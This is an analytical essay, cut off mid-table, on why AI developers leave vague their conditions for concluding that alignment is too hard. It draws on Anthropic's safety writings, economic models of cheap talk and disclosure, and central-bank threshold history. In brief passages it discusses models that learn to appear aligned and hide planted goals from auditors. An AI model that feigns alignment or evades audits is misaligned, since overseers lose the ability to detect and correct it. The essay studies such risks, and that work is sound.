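# Why AI developers leave vague what would convince them that alignment is too hard

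## What a pessimism condition is

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ alignment researchers because nobody yet knows whether the methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Several of these companies have said publicly that alignment may prove too hard, but they have rarely said what evidence would convince them of that or what they would do next.

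Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is unusually direct about the possibility that alignment is too hard. It places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI on a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides the spectrum into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough. The essay names reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible and avoiding it takes a large scientific effort, but that effort can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable because nobody can dictate values to a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should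 build or deploy one.

In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. A "near-pessimistic" scenario might instead call for halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic warned that the signs of either "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It therefore chose to act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true until sufficient evidence shows otherwise.

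The essay gives no way to tell when Anthropic would have to keep its promise. It comes closest with a remark that the failure of safety techniques would be a "key indicator" that the problem is insoluble. But techniques fail all the time in research, and Anthropic did not say which failures would count, after how many attempts or over what period, or who would judge. It did not define "sufficient evidence" either, though the whole default of caution depends on that phrase. It is also unclear whether sounding the alarm would include ceasing to train its own models, since the passage on halting concerns AI progress in general.

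Outsiders have tried to infer what the company hasn't stated from what it does. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), inferred a "revealed strategy" of racing to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. The 2023 essay is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it.

### The four parts of a crisp condition

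A pessimism condition is a statement of what evidence would lead an organisation to conclude that alignment is too hard for its present approach to succeed. The condition is crisp if it names an observation, a threshold, who decides and by when, and what the organisation will then do. Without a threshold, people can always call the evidence worrying but not yet worrying enough. Without a decider and a date, they can agree that the evidence is bad and still wait for more. If the condition doesn't say what the organisation will do, it can conclude that alignment is too hard and carry on as before.

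Take an invented developer that relies on auditing: before it releases a model, a team searches the model for goals that its makers did not intend. A vague version of its pessimism condition (also invented) might read:

> If our auditing methods prove inadequate to the risks of advanced models, we will reassess our approach and take appropriate action.

A crisp version, with invented numbers that serve only to show the form:

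> Before each new generation of models, an outside laboratory will train a hidden goal into each of twenty copies of our best current model. Our auditors will have sixty days to find the goals. If they miss more than five of the twenty in two generations in a row, our board's safety committee will announce within thirty days that our methods cannot verify that such models are aligned, and we will not train a larger model until the auditors pass.

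Nobody could show that the company had broken the vague version, because the company can decide later what "inadequate" and "appropriate" mean. With the crisp version, an outsider with the audit results could say on a particular day whether the company had kept its word.

A crisp condition can still be a bad one. Goals that a laboratory plants on purpose may be much easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training. If so, the company could pass every year even in a pessimistic world. The auditors might also get better at the test without getting better at auditing. More generally, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a rigid promise helps if its writers foresaw the future well enough, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing when the time comes.

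A crisp condition is not necessarily binding. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything, and that the real condition is whether its leaders still think pausing is a good idea. That is a fair complaint about enforcement, but if the promise is crisp, people can at least see when the company changes it.

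A developer could commit to something weaker than an unconditional halt. It could promise only to publish its conclusion, to inform its government, or to stop if named rivals stop too. These promises could still be precise.

### Why a capability threshold is not enough

Frontier developers do publish another kind of condition in their safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. These frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. For example, a threshold might be that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Karnofsky described the usual form, the if-then commitment, in an earlier report that the commenters quoted back to him. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model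 if necessary.

Anthropic announced something like this in the 2023 essay. It planned to make commitments "in the near future", which outsiders could check, to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It announced no such plan for recognising the pessimistic scenario. A company can specify dangerous abilities precisely without saying whether its alignment methods are failing.

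A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas a pessimism condition concerns whether its developers can get it to do what they intend. A model that could design a pathogen but refuses every request to do so, for the reasons its developers hoped, has crossed a capability threshold even though alignment is going well. If a model too weak to hurt anybody hides a planted goal from every auditor, that is bad news for alignment even though the model has crossed no capability threshold.

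A threshold that requires safeguards nobody can supply would force a company to stop, but it isn't necessarily a pessimism condition, because the missing safeguards may have nothing to do with alignment. Something close to this arose at Anthropic, where Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the safeguards for the higher thresholds in time, short of a pause or its equivalent. (Anthropic has since withdrawn the implied promise to pause.) The safeguard he chiefly had in mind was protection against state-backed thieves stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company could lack that protection even if its models were perfectly aligned, or have it with no idea how to align them.

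### Three explanations for the vagueness

Self-interest, honest uncertainty and the collective action problem could each explain why a company that takes the pessimistic scenario seriously would not write down how to recognise it. All three may apply at once, so the question is how much each explains.

One possible reason is self-interest. A precise condition could one day oblige a company to stop training or selling its best product, while a company without one keeps its revenue, investors and freedom of action. This could keep conditions vague even if everyone acts in good faith, because people with something to lose would object more to precise drafts. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on the 2023 essay that it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous net incentives to accelerate.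 A commenter under Karnofsky's post complained of obvious financial conflicts of interest. Neither offers evidence that money shaped the wording.

Karnofsky offers better evidence from inside Anthropic, though it concerns capability thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring the opposite could have badly damaged the company for little public benefit. (He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.) *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account from the research organisation GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the justifications for rewriting the policy. People would presumably feel more pressure when judging something as soft as whether alignment is too hard than when interpreting capability tests, and without a written condition nobody has to make that judgement.

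The case that self-interest explains this vagueness would be weaker if organisations with nothing to sell, such as nonprofits and government institutes, were equally vague. It would also be weaker if a developer published a precise condition that clearly threatened its own revenue, or if companies were just as vague about matters where precision would not hurt them.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for honest uncertainty in a reply to readers of the 2023 essay. He declined to give official probabilities for the scenarios, but said that the average view inside the company was near an even spread and that there was "no real empirical evidence" on the question so far. He wrote that the first goal for most pessimistic scenarios was to recognise being in one. That is hard because easy safety techniques may appear to work in such a scenario and then fail subtly or abruptly.

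Anthropic's essay gives a concrete example of the difficulty. Suppose research goes well and produces models that pass even very hard tests of alignment. That result would fit both a very optimistic world, where the models really are aligned, and one of the most pessimistic, where they have learnt to appear aligned. A condition based on test results cannot distinguish between the two. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internals what it is computing, would make the distinction "merely very difficult".

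More than two years later, Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, still saw little evidence to rule out a very hard problem. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, considered current models pretty well aligned but thought this was little evidence about the hard part. Developers had not yet really had to oversee systems whose work people cannot check. The misaligned behaviour they had caught was easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain text. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe from training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, his highest estimate for any danger. Developers had done little of that training when he wrote in 2025. A threshold based on the failures of current models might therefore measure the wrong thing.

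That seems a strong argument, but the uncertainty cannot be total. Hubinger himself had cut his estimate of a different risk, that the initial training on text alone would produce misalignment, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent, because the problem had not appeared as models grew. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a larger cut, lowering his probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. People who become more hopeful after good results must have some idea which results would have made them despair, and they could write that down, at least roughly.

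A company can also name who will decide and set a date for reviewing the evidence without any new science. The 2023 essay includes neither, but it is an essay on research strategy, so the omission may not mean much. Uncertainty would be a less plausible explanation for the vagueness if a formal policy had the same gaps, or if outside researchers managed to write a usable condition from the same evidence.

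According to the collective-action explanation, one developer's halt would achieve little by itself, so a promise to halt alone is the wrong one to make. Karnofsky holds this view. He doubts the situation is even a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

A halt might still do good as a warning to the world, but Karnofsky expects it would mostly look like a false alarm if the company stopped in the wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show convincingly that it is high. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an effort that included a well-resourced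 randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause to warn the world may one day be the best option, and objects only to promising it in advance.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the premise. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop, unless they have a very good reason not to. He was answering the essayist Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but thinks that demanding that developers stop unilaterally lowers the chances of survival if no global pause comes.

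Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument applies only to the last of the four parts, the consequence, and only when the consequence is a lone halt. It gives a company no reason to withhold which evidence would change its mind. A promise to halt if others halt would directly address the problem of rivals, and an earlier report of his suggested wording for a related escape clause, which frees a company from its commitments when a rival outside them is close to building a more capable model. The collective action problem would explain rather little if developers turned out to omit the observation and the threshold as well as the halt, or if they stayed just as vague about what they would do under a general agreement. A lone pause that did influence rivals or governments would be more direct evidence against this explanation.

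## What economic theory predicts about vague commitments

Economists have studied for decades why an organisation that could speak precisely might choose not to, mostly in the context of central banks and listed companies. Four of their models help distinguish how self-interest, honest uncertainty and the collective action problem would each leave a pessimism condition vague or missing. A model can show which assumptions an explanation needs and what else should be true if those assumptions hold, but it can't show that any of this happened at a particular AI company.

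### Why an interested speaker gives ranges

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Suppose a developer privately knows how hard alignment is, on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). Its readers, say government officials, know only that every value is equally likely. They read the developer's message and choose how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 1. They want the response to equal the difficulty. The developer wants a response weaker by some amount b, perhaps because regulation costs it money. Otherwise it shares their aims, so it doesn't want a response that is far too weak. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted.

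In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved a general version of this game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In every equilibrium of this game, the speaker in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

Exact numbers fail because the developer would understate the difficulty. Suppose b is 0.05 and the true difficulty is 0.8. If readers took exact numbers at face value, the developer would report 0.75 and get the response it wanted. Readers who understood this would add 0.05 to whatever they heard, so the developer would lower its report further, and so on. Ranges avoid the problem because a developer with only a few statements to choose from cannot tell a small lie, and a big lie can produce a response weaker than even the developer wants.

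For this to work, a developer whose difficulty lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two statements. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), expresses this condition as an equation for the borders, which implies that neighbouring ranges differ in length by 4b. If the shortest range has length x, then N ranges have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

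With b at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the developer can make at most three distinct statements. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, an article on software for solving such games, computed the borders for a speaker who wants a *stronger* response than the listener does, and got 0.133 and 0.467. A developer that wants a weaker response is the mirror image:

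| What the developer says (invented wording) | Difficulty covered | Readers' response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Manageable" | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Serious" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.7 |
| "Close to hopeless" | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

If the true difficulty is 0.6, the developer would like a response of 0.55. Saying "serious" gets a response of 0.7, which is too strong by 0.15, while saying "manageable" gets 0.267, which is too weak by 0.283, so the developer truthfully says "serious". The reassuring statement, "manageable", is the least precise of the three and covers more than half the scale, because readers have most reason to doubt reassurance. They can take alarming statements more literally, since this developer has no motive to exaggerate the danger.

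The amount of detail the developer can convey depends on b, the gap between the two sides' aims. When b is 0.01, the developer can make up to seven distinct statements, each covering a range. When b is 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing, because even two ranges require 4b to be below 1. At any value of b, there is also an equilibrium in which readers ignore everything the developer says. Both sides do best with as many ranges as they can sustain, so the developer loses from the vagueness too. Haubrich (1995), explaining the theory for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, contrasted an agency that wants to communicate but can't do so precisely with a lazy worker hiding from the boss.

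This model describes reports about facts the speaker already knows. A developer writes a pessimism condition before the evidence exists, and if Olah and Hubinger are right about how little anyone knows, the developer doesn't know how hard alignment is either, so it can't be concealing the answer. The model fits better when a developer describes its own unpublished test results, or says which of the three scenarios it thinks it is in.

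Jeremy Stein's model of the Federal Reserve, in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989), is closer to the case of a condition stated in advance, because the Fed's private knowledge is about its own future policy. In the model, the Fed wants to manipulate expectations and may later want to depart from the policy it led people to expect. It therefore cannot announce its aims both precisely and credibly, but it can give ranges. A developer's leaders might likewise know privately how bad the evidence would have to get before they stopped. If they wanted staff and the public to believe they would stop sooner than they really would, an exact threshold would not be credible, and a vague phrase might be the most they could convey.

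Speakers can also have reason to be vague when their aims don't conflict with their audience's. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) models a central bank that makes noisy forecasts and knows how unsure it is, while the public has its own idea of how confident the bank must be. This mismatch leads the public to misread the bank's announcements, and the bank responds by being deliberately imprecise. It speaks more precisely when it is more confident in its forecasts. Internal Fed documents and newspaper text largely fitted the model, except that the Fed reacted less to its reputation than predicted. So a developer might choose vague wording on purpose because it is honestly uncertain, and evidence that it did so deliberately would not settle whether its aims conflict with its audience's.

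Precise commitments may also have side effects. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of three decades of Fed announcements, which found that Treasury markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. The researchers did not conclude that the Fed should always say less. Similarly, if a developer had promised to stop if its auditors missed more than five of twenty planted goals, investors and rivals might react sharply to four misses, even though the company would not be obliged to do anything.

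### One sentence, several audiences

The readers in the cheap-talk game act as a single audience. A developer's actual readers include investors, staff and regulators, and each group would respond differently to learning that alignment was too hard. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models the smallest case with more than one audience. The speaker knows which of two states is true, and each of two audiences chooses between two actions. The speaker can talk to either audience in private or to both at once.

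Here is an invented example. Each number is what the developer gains if the audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| True state | Investors | Regulator | Both in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is on track | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Alignment looks too hard | −3 | +2 | −1 |

An audience can believe the developer only if the developer has no reason to lie in either state. In private, it would always tell investors that alignment was on track, so they would learn nothing from the claim. It would tell the regulator the truth in private, perhaps because a general slowdown would be welcome in the bad state, since it would bind rivals too. In public, the payoffs in the two columns are added together, and the total for the bad state is −1, so the developer would lie. Nobody could then believe its public statements, not even the regulator, who could have believed the same words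 in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

The result depends on how much each audience matters. If the gain from an informed regulator in the bad state were 4 rather than 2, the public total would be +1 and the developer would be honest in public. Investors would then learn something it could not have credibly told them in private. A speaker whom neither audience could trust in private might even be credible to both in public. Farrell and Gibbons suggest the example of a company that faces opposing temptations because it wants to look rich to a bond-rater and poor to a union. A developer that wants investors to think alignment is easy and legislators to think it deserves a large research grant might be in the same position.

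So a mixed audience can make a speaker either more or less honest. Pessimism conditions seem to face a bigger problem when the speaker could be credible but still prefers to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay as long as she thinks she has a reasonable chance, so a boss who wants to keep both should not reveal the winner.

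Suppose only the developer knows whether it would halt if the evidence turned bad. Investors would leave if they became more than 60 per cent sure that it would halt, and safety researchers would leave if they became more than 60 per cent sure that it would not. If both groups think the odds are even, both stay. A clear answer would drive away one group or the other, so the company has a strong reason never to write the answer down, even though nobody has lied and neither group is foolish.

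The game is a limited guide to real companies. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might keep a speaker honest even when lying would serve its short-term interest. They also note that with three states, the speaker might reveal one without distinguishing between the other two. Their result that a speaker who has reason to be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public depends on having only two states. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found cases with three types of speaker in which private statements convey information but no public statement is credible.

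In these games, every listener takes the same meaning from a sentence, but a real company can pick words that people understand differently. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that strategic ambiguity, vagueness kept because it serves the speaker, was essential to running organisations. It lets people with different goals unite behind one statement, and it makes change easier. It also leaves listeners to fill the gaps based on what they already think of the speaker, and it helps people in privileged positions stay there. Anthropic's 2023 promise to "sound the alarm" would serve several of these purposes, intended or not. A worried researcher can read it as a promise to stop training, and an investor as a promise to publish a report.

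Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast the tradition of Eisenberg, who viewed ambiguity favorably, with one that sees it as a lasting obstacle to collective action because nobody can tell what needs fixing. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of New Zealand's major science-funding agency, argues that public bodies generally have a wider range of stakeholders than companies, and that their communicators may use ambiguity to manage the competing demands. So if nonprofits and government institutes turn out to be as vague as companies, the need to satisfy several audiences could still be part of the cause.

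### What readers should make of silence

Developers can go beyond statements by publishing audit results or showing the minutes of a board meeting that adopted a private stopping rule. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the earlier theory into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie about it. If readers can check what a company shows them, they can also draw conclusions from what it withholds.

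Suppose many developers each have a private stopping rule, with quality spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 1 (excellent). If none publishes, readers assume each rule is average, at 0.5. Every developer with a rule better than 0.5 then gains by publishing it. The average among those still silent drops to 0.25, so developers above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst rule has nothing to gain. Readers should therefore treat silence as a sign of a very poor rule, and a developer with even a middling rule should publish it promptly.

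Since developers do keep silent, one of the assumptions must fail. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) assumes that disclosure has a cost, for instance because rivals learn from it. In a simple version using the scale above, if publishing costs 0.1, only companies with rules better than 0.2 publish, and readers value the silent ones at 0.1. At a cost of 0.3, every company below 0.6 stays silent, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes. Silence still counts somewhat against a company, but less so as the cost rises.

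*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) assumes that disclosure is free, but that investors can't be sure the manager knows anything, and a manager who knows nothing can't prove it. If one developer in four really has no stopping rule or evidence worth showing, the cut-off works out to a third on the same scale. Developers with something to show keep quiet if it falls in the worst third, and readers can't distinguish them from those with nothing. If four in five really had nothing to show, the cut-off would rise to about 0.47.

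Honest uncertainty and self-interest can both help explain why commitments stay vague. The more believable it is that nobody knows what bad evidence would look like, the safer it is for a developer that does have a bad result or an embarrassing rule to say nothing. Real uncertainty at some companies therefore makes it easier for others to hide what they know. That should become harder as research advances and "we don't know" becomes less believable.

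The reasoning from silence also works only if readers agree on what counts as good news and know which way the speaker wants to move opinion. A stopping rule that triggers easily may reassure a safety researcher but alarm a shareholder. Silence is then hard to interpret, because the company might be hiding a rule that is too strict for shareholders or too lax for safety researchers.

### When a promise may have to be broken

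The models so far deal with information, but a crisp pessimism condition also includes a promise to act. The classic argument for binding oneself comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the government pays. It would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind. A government can want to break a promise later even if it has learned nothing new since making it.

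A developer might face the same problem. Its leaders may sincerely want to stop if alignment proves too hard, but also expect that they will then have customers to serve and some reason to wait for one more experiment before stopping. Precommitment would protect them from their own later judgement, but it would also prevent them from using that judgement when it is sound, which is the core of Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises.

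A simple example in made-up units illustrates the trade-off. A developer is considering whether to publish a promise to halt if a precise condition is met. There is a 10 per cent chance that the evidence will one day meet the condition, and 40 per cent of such cases would be false alarms. The developer would lose 30 units by halting, or 10 by breaking the promise, through lost reputation or legal trouble. Publishing earns trust worth 0.5 units. If the alarm were true, the developer would halt even without the promise.

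The promise therefore matters only when there is a false alarm. The company will then break its word, because doing so costs 10 and keeping it would cost 30. The expected cost of publishing is 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the company publishes.

Now let somebody strengthen enforcement:

| Cost of breaking the promise | On a false alarm the company | Expected cost of publishing | Decision |
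| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | breaks its promise | 0.4 | publishes |
| 20 | breaks its promise | 0.8 | stays vague |
| 40 | halts needlessly | 1.2 | stays vague |

With a penalty of 20, the company stays vague, although it is no less willing to stop on a true alarm than before. Stronger enforcement can therefore lead companies to volunteer fewer precise promises. The threshold in this example is a penalty of 12.5, and actual liability rules may impose penalties above or below it. An enforcer who could *require* a precise condition would not have this problem.

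Honest uncertainty affects the calculation through the rate of false alarms. With a penalty of 20, the company would publish if fewer than a quarter of firings were false, rather than 40 per cent. A developer with good tests can reasonably make promises that would be reckless for one with poor tests, even if both have the same commercial interests. In this example, the expected loss from a precise commitment is the chance of error multiplied by the penalty for breaking one's word, so reducing either makes precision more attractive. Because the two are multiplied, no single share of the blame belongs to incentives.

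The discouraging effect of enforcement also depends on the assumption that the company would stop anyway on a true alarm. Kydland and Prescott worried about people who wouldn't, and leaders who distrust the company's future conduct have reason to ask for a heavier penalty. Suppose the present leaders want the company to stop on true alarms, but expect that their successors would accept a penalty of up to 15 to carry on after one. With a penalty of 10, the successors break the promise on every alarm, true or false, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the company never stops. With a penalty of 20, they break it only on false alarms, so the expected cost falls to 0.8 and the present leaders get the halt they wanted on true ones. They would publish if they valued such a halt at more than 5 units, which isn't much if the alternative is a catastrophe.

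### What a company gains by being crisp

The 0.5 units of trust in the example stand for substantial benefits, including easier recruitment. If able researchers prefer to work for a company that would stop when it ought to, a clear condition for stopping may attract people whom money alone would not. It may also help to keep them, although the promotion example suggests that the same commitment could drive investors away.

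A promise can be informative because an insincere company would expect a larger penalty for making it. Suppose a second developer's leaders would never halt, even on a true alarm. With a penalty of 10, it would break its promise every time the condition fired, for an expected penalty of 1. The first developer, which would stop on true alarms, has an expected penalty of only 0.4. If trust is worth 0.5, the sincere company publishes and the insincere one doesn't, so readers learn something from publication. This works only for penalties between 5 and 12.5. Below that range both companies publish and readers can't tell which one means it, while above it neither publishes. A moderate penalty is therefore best for drawing out informative voluntary promises.

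The developer would benefit from credibility in the cheap-talk game too. With b at 0.05 and three possible statements, its average loss is about 0.018. If it could commit in advance to revealing the difficulty exactly, readers would always respond correctly. Their response would be 0.05 stronger than the developer liked, but the developer's average loss would be only 0.0025. More generally, according to Wolitzky's notes, speakers typically do better if they can commit beforehand to what they will disclose. A developer could partly do this by letting an outside laboratory publish its audit results, whatever they are.

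Rivals might also follow. Suppose publishing makes a competitor five percentage points more likely to adopt a matching condition, and the company values a match at 10 units. The benefit then rises by 0.5 to 1, which is enough to justify publishing even with a penalty of 20. Whether publishing has this effect is an empirical question. A company that expects no such effect could still promise to halt only if its rivals did. If they would halt in a quarter of the cases in which the condition was met, the expected cost with a penalty of 20 would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. A conditional promise presumably earns less trust, but a small gain in trust would be enough to justify an expected cost of 0.2.

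### Predictions to check against the record

The models don't all point the same way, which is useful, because it means that evidence can favour some over others.

- If developers shade what they say in order to soften the response, their reassuring statements will cover a wide range of situations and their alarming ones will be specific. Developers with less at stake will draw finer distinctions.
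- If the trouble lies in having several audiences, a developer will tell a regulator in confidence what it won't publish. Investors and safety staff will read the same public sentence in different ways, and public bodies with many stakeholders will be vague as well.
- If silence is safe because outsiders can't tell who has evidence, developers will publish flattering results in detail and unflattering ones rarely. They will find it harder to keep quiet as testing methods improve.
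- If the fear of having to break a promise is what matters, wording will loosen as penalties rise, unless the tests have also become more reliable. Leaders who doubt their company's future resolve will seek outside enforcement.
- If honest uncertainty is the main cause, developers will leave blank only the observation and the threshold, and will fill them in as evidence accumulates.
- If the collective action problem is the main cause, developers will leave out only the promise to halt alone.

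## What happened when other institutions published thresholds

Two central banks published precise thresholds in 2012 and 2013 and had dropped them by the spring of 2014. Both had cut interest rates almost to zero after the financial crisis and wanted people to believe rates would stay there, because households and businesses borrow more if they expect cheap credit to last.

### Two unemployment thresholds

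In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its main rate between 0 and 0.25 per cent "at least as long as" unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, the Fed projected inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. This was slightly weaker than a promise, since the Fed said only that it "currently anticipates" this. Jeremy Stein, whose 1989 model had explained the Fed's vagueness, was by then one of its governors and voted for the statement.

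The Bank of England followed in August 2013. Its rate-setting committee said in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) that it intended not to raise its rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel this guidance. The first was a judgement that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher. The second was that expectations of inflation were no longer in line with the 2 per cent target. The third was a public warning from a separate committee that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators couldn't otherwise contain. The committee voted eight to one for the guidance, and the dissenter only wanted a shorter horizon for the first knockout, according to the *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013).

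The starting figures come from Total Investor's *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012) and City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. The City AM article estimated that Britain needed about 750,000 more jobs to bring unemployment down to 7 per cent. The Fed had earlier tied its low rate to a date, mid-2015, and said the new thresholds were consistent with that date.

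| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Latest figure at the announcement | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Rough date implied for a rate rise | mid-2015 | second half of 2016 |
| Date the bank dropped the threshold | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| Latest figure at that point | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| First figure below the threshold | April 2014 | three months to February 2014 |

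Unemployment fell much faster than either bank had expected, and it stopped being the guide to the economy that they had assumed it was. In Britain, employers hired quickly while output per worker stayed weak, so unemployment came close to 7 per cent with the economy still well short of its capacity. Both banks then replaced a statistics office's figure with their own judgement. The Fed promised to consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. The Bank of England said it would wait until the economy had used up more of its spare capacity, which nobody can observe directly and which the Bank estimated itself.

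This supports the explanation that AI developers are vague because they are honestly uncertain. Neither bank had a product to sell or a rival to beat, and both had far better data than anyone has on alignment, yet both dropped their numerical conditions within a year and a half. Learning more made them vaguer because it showed them they had picked a poor indicator. But both had published a number despite their uncertainty, knowing it might mislead them, and the Bank of England wrote down its exceptions in advance.

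Central bank thresholds differ most from a pessimism condition in what happens once they are met. The Bank of England called 7 per cent unemployment a threshold and "not a trigger", meaning that reaching it would only oblige the committee to reconsider its policy. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, described the knockouts in the same way. When unemployment reached their thresholds, the Bank and the Fed both reconsidered and kept rates where they were. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, and the Bank of England's next move, in August 2016, was a cut. Both banks therefore kept their word without having to do anything painful, whereas a developer whose condition was met would have to stop training its best model, or at least announce that its methods had failed.

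The other big difference is that government statisticians measure unemployment on an agreed scale. The Bank chose it partly because the figures are rarely revised much and the public understands the measure. Outsiders could use it too. In *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), published four months after the announcement, the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, compared its own forecast with the 7 per cent threshold and the knockouts. Nobody could do that for the difficulty of alignment, because it has no agreed unit and no statistics office measures it.

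The method behind the Bank's first knockout could still be a partial substitute for an agreed test of alignment. Committee members would each state the probability of high inflation, and the committee would use the average to decide whether it was more likely than not. A developer could likewise ask twenty named researchers, some from outside the company, how likely its methods are to fail on the next generation of models, and commit to act if the average passed a stated level. This would give the developer a clear threshold, but the researchers would know what their answers could trigger, which might influence them.

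### When breaking a promise costs something

Political scientists have run experiments on what happens to an institution that goes back on its word, which the banks' experience can't show. These experiments measure audience costs, the approval a leader loses at home by making a foreign threat and then backing down. Audience costs are hard to measure from real crises, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of approval avoid making threats they might have to drop. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by using invented crises in opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a leader who stayed out of a conflict from the start, and others read about one who threatened force and then backed down. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two leaders. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they were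 larger when the leader had escalated further before backing down.

Later work mostly agrees that the effect exists. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) counts many experiments that find it, but points out that people in the other country may not notice it, in which case the threat is no more credible to them. A developer that hoped to influence its rivals by binding itself would face the same problem.

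Scholars disagree more about why respondents object. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so a survey that shows them an inconsistent leader primes them to disapprove. This challenges the view that voters are protecting their country's reputation abroad. A general dislike of inconsistency should apply to a company's broken safety promise as much as to a dropped threat, but a survey that tells every respondent about the inconsistency will overstate the backlash against a broken promise that most people never hear about.

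A promise to halt is a promise not to do something, whereas the standard experiment concerns a threat to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* considers promises not to act, and argues that if the public values consistency, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Each target had a quantity, a baseline and a date. The researchers used the companies' own answers to a survey by CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company hadn't met it and stopped mentioning it before its final year, but kept answering the survey.

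| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Covered by the media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
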